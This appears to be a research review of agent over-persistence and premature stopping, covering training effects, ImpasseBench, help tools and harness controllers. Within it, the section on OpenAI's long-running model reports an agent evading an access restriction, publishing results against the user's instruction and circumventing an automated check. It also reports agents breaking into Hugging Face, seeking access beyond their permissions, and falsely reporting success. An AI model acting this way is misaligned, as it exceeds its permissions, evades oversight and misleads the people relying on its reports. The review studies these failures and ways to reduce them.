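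Outcome-based training did not fix early guessing. It lowered average accuracy across three models and three benchmarks by 1.0 point with the GRPO algorithm and by 5.1 points with PPO. In Qwen3.5-4B, GRPO cut the share of attempts that ended without an answer from 9.6% to 0.7%, but the share that ended in a wrong answer given too early rose from 59.1% to 62.1%. The other two models already answered nearly every time and changed little.

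The same training pressure can therefore lead to different behavior on different tasks. A guess may earn the reward on a question with a few possible answers. It won't repair a backup job, so an agent given that task has to keep trying or make the job look finished.

Sin and colleagues wanted to teach agents to stop at the right time. Their simulator has the rules of each task built in, so it can calculate the exact probability of each remaining answer after every step. A teacher program uses these probabilities to value the possible next actions, and the agent's reward depends on how well its action matches the teacher's. With two cups left, lifting either one scores about 0, while answering scores about −7.4 even if the guess is right.

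After training, the share of answers that the three models gave too early fell from between 76% and 87% to between 44% and 46%, and average accuracy rose by 17.1 points. Before each action, the agents also listed the answers they considered possible. When untrained models listed several and the evidence was still insufficient, they answered anyway between 3% and 68% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. The trained agents did so between 0.1% and 2.2% of the time.

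This training improved the agents' decisions about when to stop more than their understanding. The trained agents' lists were not consistently more accurate, and their steps didn't add more evidence than the untrained agents' steps did. The untrained agents had often recognized their uncertainty without acting on it, like the reasoning models that expressed doubt and answered anyway.

However, the trained agents didn't learn when to stop searching. In Minesweeper, the teacher program gathered sufficient evidence in 83% of cases, but the trained agents gave an answer in only 3% to 16%. One agent left 81 Minesweeper games unanswered, and in 44 of those its last ten turns added no evidence. Across all the games used to test the trained skills, 19% of attempts ended without an answer, compared with 7% before training.

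The reward probably explains this. A useless extra step lowered the score by about 0.2, or 0.5 in Minesweeper, while a premature answer lowered it by several points, so an agent that was unsure whether it had enough evidence was better off continuing. Because the comparison uses the same models before and after training, it gives unusually direct evidence that a reward can produce over-persistence without any change in the human text a model learned from. It doesn't show that the agents became worse at recognizing a dead end, since the untrained agents usually answered before they reached one.

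The method also needs a simulator that can calculate the exact probabilities. Nobody can calculate the chance that an unfamiliar backup system can be repaired within the agent's permissions, so a developer would have to estimate it.

### Learning to continue from examples

Parts of post-training other than outcome rewards could also make agents less ready to stop. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" when agents were partway through a task. The agents could ask what the task was, but often continued without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol took another action in 81% of its responses in simulated household tasks, 37% in science tasks and 95% in online shopping. It was much more likely to continue when the record suggested an obvious next step. In the household tasks, it acted 99.7% of the time in those cases, but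 28.9% when it still had to choose what to do.

They also tested how training changes this behavior. They gave seven open-weight models an unchanged record of earlier steps with a complete new task, for which the originally recorded action was wrong. The models generally became more likely to take that action as fine-tuning on recorded runs progressed. Qwen3-4B also took it more often after reinforcement learning.

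None of these agents had failed at anything, so this isn't over-persistence. But an agent that bases its next step on the record instead of the task may miss the point where it should stop. Imitation alone produced the change in the seven models, so not every such tendency comes from outcome rewards.

The length of the training examples can also affect when a model stops. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to imitate a stronger model's completed runs on command-line tasks. They cut the same runs off at different lengths, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. With the shortest examples, of about 4,000 tokens, the agent tended to stop too early and succeeded in 78 attempts, compared with 111 when the examples ran to 12,000 tokens. With 16,000 tokens it succeeded in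 110, but successful attempts took 12.7 steps on average instead of 10.8.

Dang and colleagues call the last result over-persistence, though the word fits only loosely because all of those attempts succeeded. Their averages show that a developer's choice of examples can change how long an agent works, even without a reward for finishing, but leave open whether the agent would also continue after success had become impossible.

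### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) provides evidence that is more relevant to the backup case, but much less controlled. It describes an internal model trained to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they reached a limit set by their computing environment. The new model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way around the limit.

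In one case, the model spent about an hour getting past a restriction on outside access and then published its results, although the user had told it to share them only internally. In another, it got around an automated check while trying to obtain other systems' solutions. OpenAI paused the model's internal use, wrote new tests based on these failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that can interrupt a session. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

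The agent readily changes its method but doesn't give up the task, which is what a reward for completion would encourage. OpenAI's account can't show that such a reward caused this behavior, because it compares different models, gives no rates for either, and doesn't report an experiment in which only one part of the training changed. OpenAI also chose which incidents to publish and had an interest in showing that its response worked.

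Greater ability is a plausible alternative explanation for greater persistence. OpenAI writes that earlier models were less persistent and also failed to find a weakness in the restrictions. A model that is better at finding such weaknesses has a higher chance of success, *p*, so continuing has a higher expected reward even if the reward for success is unchanged. An increase in persistence from one model to the next could therefore come from ability, a change in rewards, or both.

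Some of the failures may have had more to do with instructions than with stopping. In the publishing case, the model followed the public benchmark's rules, which called for participants to post their results openly, instead of the user's. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and says that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This suggests that forgotten limits contributed to the failures, and fits Liu and colleagues' evidence that agents can lose sight of their task. But forgetting can't explain the automated check case, because the model wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to get around the check.

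OpenAI may already have much of what it needs for a better test. To evaluate its monitor, it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It could run versions of the model from before and after each training change through the same situations, in a sealed environment without the monitor, and count how often each version stopped and returned to the user. It could also vary how much work the model had already done to test whether past effort made it less willing to stop.

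In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organization that tests AI models, investigated and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation scored its results, not stealing the answers. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of blocked coding agents, attributes the incident to training for completion. METR's finding is compatible with that, since training on scores gives a model reason to learn how scoring works. But the finding fits an attempt to satisfy a grader at least as well as an inability to stop after failure, and we can't tell which was responsible without comparing differently trained models.

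## How long coding agents continue once they have evidence that they are blocked

The experiment closest to the blocked backup job is ImpasseBench, a benchmark that *Knowing When to Stop* introduced in October 2026. It gives a coding agent a bug that it could ordinarily fix, then breaks something in the agent's environment. Across 19,371 runs of eight models, within the first few steps agents usually had good evidence that they were blocked, but many continued for dozens more steps.

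### Marking the point of sufficient evidence

The benchmark uses twelve faults and 102 repair tasks from ten Python projects. Six of the faults need outside help, such as a full disk or a lost connection to the sandbox, the isolated computer on which the agent works. Three prevent testing but still allow useful edits, and two clear up if the agent tries again. In the twelfth, the reported bug is already gone. The benchmark can therefore detect when an agent stops too early as well as too late.

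Agents can run commands, edit files and end the run by declaring the task complete, with an option to say they could not verify the work. They have up to 80 steps per run, which was enough for 98.5% of runs with no fault or only a temporary fault.

For each fault, the researchers wrote a rule that identifies the step at which the agent's record contains enough evidence that it is blocked. In one task, the agent has to fix sqlparse, a code library, but the source folder belongs to the administrator account and the agent can only read it. The evidence is enough once the agent has had an edit refused and has either seen who owns the folder or tried and failed to change the permissions. A refused edit alone isn't enough, because the agent might be able to change the permissions itself.

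In one run of this task, Gemini 3.5 Flash made 67 more calls after it had enough evidence that it was blocked. Some of these calls were attempts to get around the restriction, and it stopped only when it ran out of steps. The paper's illustration says the evidence was sufficient at step 5, but its detailed record says step 13. In a matching run with a tool for asking a human, the agent had enough evidence at step 12 and asked for help at step 43.

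The rules are reasonable, but they rely on the experimenter's knowledge of the fault. A lost connection counts as permanent after three failures in a row because the temporary version always recovers after two, but an agent that tries a fourth time doesn't know that.

One of the faults, a missing software package, also doesn't always require outside help. In a follow-up experiment on other tasks, an agent without a required package solved at least 46 of 100 tasks and never asked for help. This fault accounts for only 6% of the main comparison, so it can't explain the overall result.

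### What agents did with the evidence

The researchers ran each combination of model, task and fault twice. In the second run, they gave the agent a tool that ends the run and reports the problem to a human, and told it to use the tool for lasting infrastructure problems it can't resolve. The table covers the six faults classed as needing outside help. Every row except the first includes only pairs in which the agent got sufficient evidence that it was blocked in both runs.

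| Measure | Without the help tool | With the help tool |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached sufficient evidence | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Average step at which they reached it | 7.51 | 7.52 |
| Average number of later calls | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Ended within ten steps of that point | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Used up their steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |

The tool had little effect on when the evidence appeared, but it more than halved the number of calls agents made afterward. These are averages, and the results differed greatly between models.

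| Model | Later calls without the tool | Change with the tool | Ran out of steps without the tool | Ran out of steps with the tool | Asked for help when they had the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.1 | −6.8 | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.5 | −8.9 | 0% | 0% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | −42.4 | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.5 | −30.4 | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
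| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | −30.4 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.9 | −45.0 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 21.9 | −4.2 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 14.6 | −0.9 | 0.6% | 0% | 19.7% |

The two GPT-5.6 models never ran out of steps, even without the help tool. The Qwen models rarely ran out, because they tended to end the run themselves and report that they couldn't verify the work. They rarely used the help tool, so it changed their behavior least.

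Skill at repairing code doesn't explain these differences. When no fault was present, the GPT-5.6 models solved the most tasks and the Qwen models the fewest, yet both families stopped by themselves. Haiku and Kimi, which solved a number in between, were the most persistent. Models from the same developer behaved alike, which suggests that something in each developer's training affects how long its models persist.

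The researchers attribute over-persistence to training for completion, and an outcome reward that gives no credit for stopping would encourage it. But the study tested eight fully post-trained models and didn't compare them with earlier versions, so this explanation is a conjecture. The GPT-5.6 results also suggest that such training, if OpenAI used it, doesn't always lead a model to exhaust its budget. OpenAI rewarded the earlier gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it couldn't finish, and may have done something similar for the GPT-5.6 models.

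### Recognizing a block and acting on it

A model may not understand that it is blocked even when the record contains sufficient evidence, but the results with the help tool give some reason to think that the models often did. They asked for help much more often when they had the tool, although the evidence appeared at the same point, and 99.7% of their reports fully described what was blocked. Apparently, an agent can recognize a block and still not act on it until it has an accepted way to stop.

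Permission to stop therefore changed behavior without any retraining. The experiment added the tool and the instructions together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The basic tools also made stopping slightly awkward, because an agent that hadn't managed to change a single line could end the run only by calling a tool named `task_complete` and marking the work as unverified. A useful control would keep the basic tools and add only a sentence saying that stopping when blocked is acceptable.

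The instructions mentioned only infrastructure problems, and the permission didn't make agents more willing to stop for other reasons. When the reported bug was already gone, the right response was to say so and leave the code alone. Agents did this in 10.7% of runs without the tool and 11.5% with it.

Even when an agent stops on time, its report may not be enough for someone else to continue the work. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 74.1% of the reports sufficient. The most common omission was the agent's own progress, which 35.7% of reports described only in part. The researchers haven't checked these ratings against human judgments.

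Some agents looked for ways around the block, as OpenAI's long-running model did. Agents made at least one unsafe request, such as seeking access beyond their permissions, in 3.9% of runs without the help tool and 0.7% of runs with it. All of these requests came after the agent had sufficient evidence that it was blocked. This is not very surprising, because the evidence usually arrived so early that most of the run came after it. Runs with the tool were also shorter, which gave agents fewer opportunities to make such requests, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that agents became more cautious at each step.

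### Whether failed work made stopping harder

ImpasseBench varied whether agents could ask for help, but not how much work they had already done, so it can't directly test for a sunk cost effect. Two of its faults allow a rough comparison. One cuts the sandbox connection after the agent's first successful command, and the other cuts it after the agent has edited the code.

If past work made stopping harder, agents should have ended the run in the expected way less often after the later failure than after the earlier one. Without the help tool, they did so slightly more often, 78.8% of the time compared with 74.5%. This is only weak evidence against a sunk cost effect, because agents that had edited the code also had a possible repair to submit, which made stopping more worthwhile.

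The timing of stops could provide a better test. Suppose an agent has the same chance, *q*, of stopping at each step, however much failed work it has done. The chance that it stops within ten steps is then

1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰.

The observed 20.3% implies that *q* is about 2.2%. At that value, with roughly 72 steps left, about 19% of runs should reach the limit, but 34.0% did. Runs that continued past the first ten steps were therefore less likely to stop at each later step, as would happen with a sunk cost effect.

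But pooling different models would produce the same pattern. The runs still going after fifty steps came mostly from models such as Haiku and Kimi, which rarely stopped at any point. Calculating *q* separately for each model and fault, at different points in the run, would help distinguish the two explanations.

Agents also differed in how they continued. After losing the sandbox connection early, Kimi made 71 further calls on average and Haiku made 74. About 79% of Kimi's were exact repeats of earlier calls, compared with 6% of Haiku's. Varying the commands didn't help Haiku, because no command could reach the sandbox. With the help tool, Haiku's average fell to 3 calls, while Kimi still made 45.

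### The cost of stopping sooner

Making it easier to ask for help also led some agents to give up on tasks they could have completed. When the connection was due to recover after two failed calls, agents asked for help in 10 of the 816 runs where they had the tool. In all ten, they submitted no repair and failed the task. Nine of the ten were runs of GPT-5.6 Terra, the model that stopped fastest when a block was permanent.

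Terra asked for help in 9 of the 15 runs in which its file editor failed first, but in none of the 87 in which a shell command failed first. Terra's earlier choices determined which tool failed, so the editor failure may not have caused the difference. Still, the requests were premature, because in the 14 comparable runs where Terra or Kimi continued after an editor failure, the agent always produced a repair, and eight of the repairs passed the tests.

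For Terra, the help tool saved about nine calls per permanent block, but it also led the model to abandon about 9% of runs with a temporary connection failure. Whether the tool helps Terra overall depends on how common each fault is. The case for the tool is much stronger for Haiku and Kimi, which used nearly all their steps without it.

### Deciding before any work has failed

Agents can also go ahead with an impossible task before they have put any work into it. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (May 2026), Cheng, Cai and colleagues asked nine models to judge whether a task was feasible before starting it. To make the impossible tasks, they ran three models on solvable ones and removed the tools that every successful run had used. For example, a task might require a payment but offer no payment tool. People checked 283 of the 1,036 resulting tasks and judged 94.7% of those to be impossible.

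The false continue rate is the share of impossible tasks that a model treats as feasible. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average, at 23.5%, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B had the highest, at 73.9%. Going ahead and failing used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping early. Past effort can't explain these errors, because the models had not yet done any work.

These runs may not all have been failures, though. For each of the nine models, the study reports as many correct results on the supposedly impossible tasks as decisions to continue (223 for GPT-5.5). Either the table of correct results actually counts every decision to continue, or every run that continued succeeded, which would contradict the figures on the cost of failure. In 91 of 100 sampled cases of this kind, the model answered without calling any of the required tools, perhaps from memory, which is different from persisting with a blocked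 task.

The same model can judge feasibility much better as a planner. Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% of impossible tasks when it worked alone. When it planned the work and a second model carried it out, the pair continued on only 2.6% or 4.1%, depending on the second model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner has to list the capabilities a task requires, which exposes missing tools early. The lower rate is useful only if the planner still accepts feasible tasks.

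### Finishing too early

On other tasks, agents are more likely to stop too soon. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care, for example by finding out which insurer pays for a walker, getting a prescription and placing the order. Every case has a valid solution, so giving up is never the right choice.

Agents left required work undone in 1,053 of 1,974 runs. In 744 of those (71%), the agent ended the case itself, while 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. Agents that ended a case early had usually made some progress, since only 3% of those runs lacked any operation such as placing an order.

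Models again varied in how often they reached the 150-action limit. All 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before it, while a model called Inkling reached it in 54% of its runs. The same model can also behave differently in the two benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of steps in 40.5% of the blocked repairs when it didn't have the help tool. In the patient cases, it averaged only 67 steps, although it achieved all the required outcomes in 29% of runs.

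One likely reason is that the two kinds of task give different signs of failure. A coding agent sees a refused edit or a failing test, which is clear evidence that the job isn't done. In the patient cases, the agent never sees the list of required outcomes and may have no sign that anything is missing. Of 717 final summaries that clearly claimed success, 233 came from runs that had not achieved every required outcome. Early finishing may therefore often be a mistake about whether the work is complete rather than a decision to give up.

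Vasudevan and colleagues also gave two models a solution to follow. The share of runs that achieved every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. These models could do the work once they had been shown what was required, so helping them find the missing steps would probably improve results more than telling them to try harder.

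*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) blocked some of the tools needed for retail tasks but always left another route to the answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.9% without blocks to 11.4% under the most severe blocking. Agents struggled most when failures gave no explicit error. Most of the faults in ImpasseBench produce clear messages, which helps explain why evidence of the block appeared so quickly there. An agent might need much longer to recognize that a tool is blocked if the tool returns plausible but wrong results.

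### Prompts and harnesses

A prompt can encourage an agent to continue even when the task is impossible. In *The Troy Moment* (September 2026), Zhang tested three models on seven repair tasks in which one test contradicts the correct behavior of the code. The agent may not edit the test, so it can't pass honestly. The agent learns of the contradiction from the first message, so the experiment measures what it does once it knows it is blocked, not whether it can notice a block.

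Zhang compared two sets of instructions. The first prohibited the agent from editing the tests but didn't say how it should end the run. The second, adapted from an existing benchmark, told the agent to stop if it found a faulty test. It also encouraged the agent to run the tests repeatedly, and its list of tips ended with "If tests fail, analyze the feedback and iterate." Under both sets, the agent could stop or ask a human for help.

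| Model | Asked a human, first instructions | Asked a human, second instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 of 25 runs | 6 of 28 runs |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15 of 26 runs | 0 of 17 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 28 runs | 0 of 14 runs |

These counts combine four versions of the first message, some of which described another agent breaking rules or falsely stated that the agent had permission to edit the test. Fable left the protected tests alone under both sets of instructions, but the wording affected whether it asked for help. Under the second set, it usually stopped without asking.

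The advice to iterate didn't keep Fable working indefinitely, perhaps because the same prompt gave a specific condition for stopping. Zhang didn't test the advice without that condition, so the effect of the advice alone is unknown. The two prompts also differ in several other ways, and the samples are small. Removing one sentence at a time from the prompt would show whether "iterate" makes agents persist and whether an explicit stopping rule cancels that effect.

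The harness, the program that passes commands and results between a model and its tools, can also affect when an agent stops. Because Qwen3-Coder 30B seldom used ImpasseBench's help tool, the researchers added a monitor to the model's harness. For example, when the record included a refused edit, the file's ownership and a refused permission change, the monitor listed these facts, prompted the agent to review what work was still possible, and offered a partly completed request for help.

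On 102 new tasks with five faults, the share of runs in which the model asked for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script then repaired the environment and let the agent resume, and the share of tasks solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. When the agent couldn't edit source files, requests for help rose from 4 to 79 out of 102. Requests stayed at about 60 when the sandbox connection failed, a fault for which the monitor gave no reminder.

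This supports the earlier suggestion that agents may decide well about stopping but rarely consider it unprompted. Part of the improvement may have come from the partly completed request, which made asking easier. The experiment didn't test the effect of that request separately from the effect of prompting agents to consider stopping.

Other harnesses push agents to do more work. In *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, Vats (2026) used a second model as a controller for an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the agent tried to finish, the controller could let it finish or tell it to verify its work. After repeated failures, and at regular intervals, the controller could tell the agent to continue, investigate or recover, or it could abandon the run.

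On 21 command-line tasks, a controller called Jev increased the cost per attempt by 19%, while the success rate stayed at 73.0%. Without a controller, 87% of the agent's attempts to finish were in runs that passed, so most extra checks would have covered work that was already correct. A comparison controller that made random choices at about Jev's usual rates had a similar success rate and added no detectable cost.

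Neither Jev nor Claude Haiku 5.5, the other model Vats tested as a controller, ever abandoned a run. All 15 attempts at one task failed across the different setups, and each continued until it reached a time or spending limit. The controllers hadn't done any of the failed work, so attachment to their own effort can't explain why they let the attempts continue. They may have judged that success was still possible, since the tasks did have solutions. The harness also recorded an abandoned run as a failure, so stopping a hopeless attempt could save money but not improve the controller's result.
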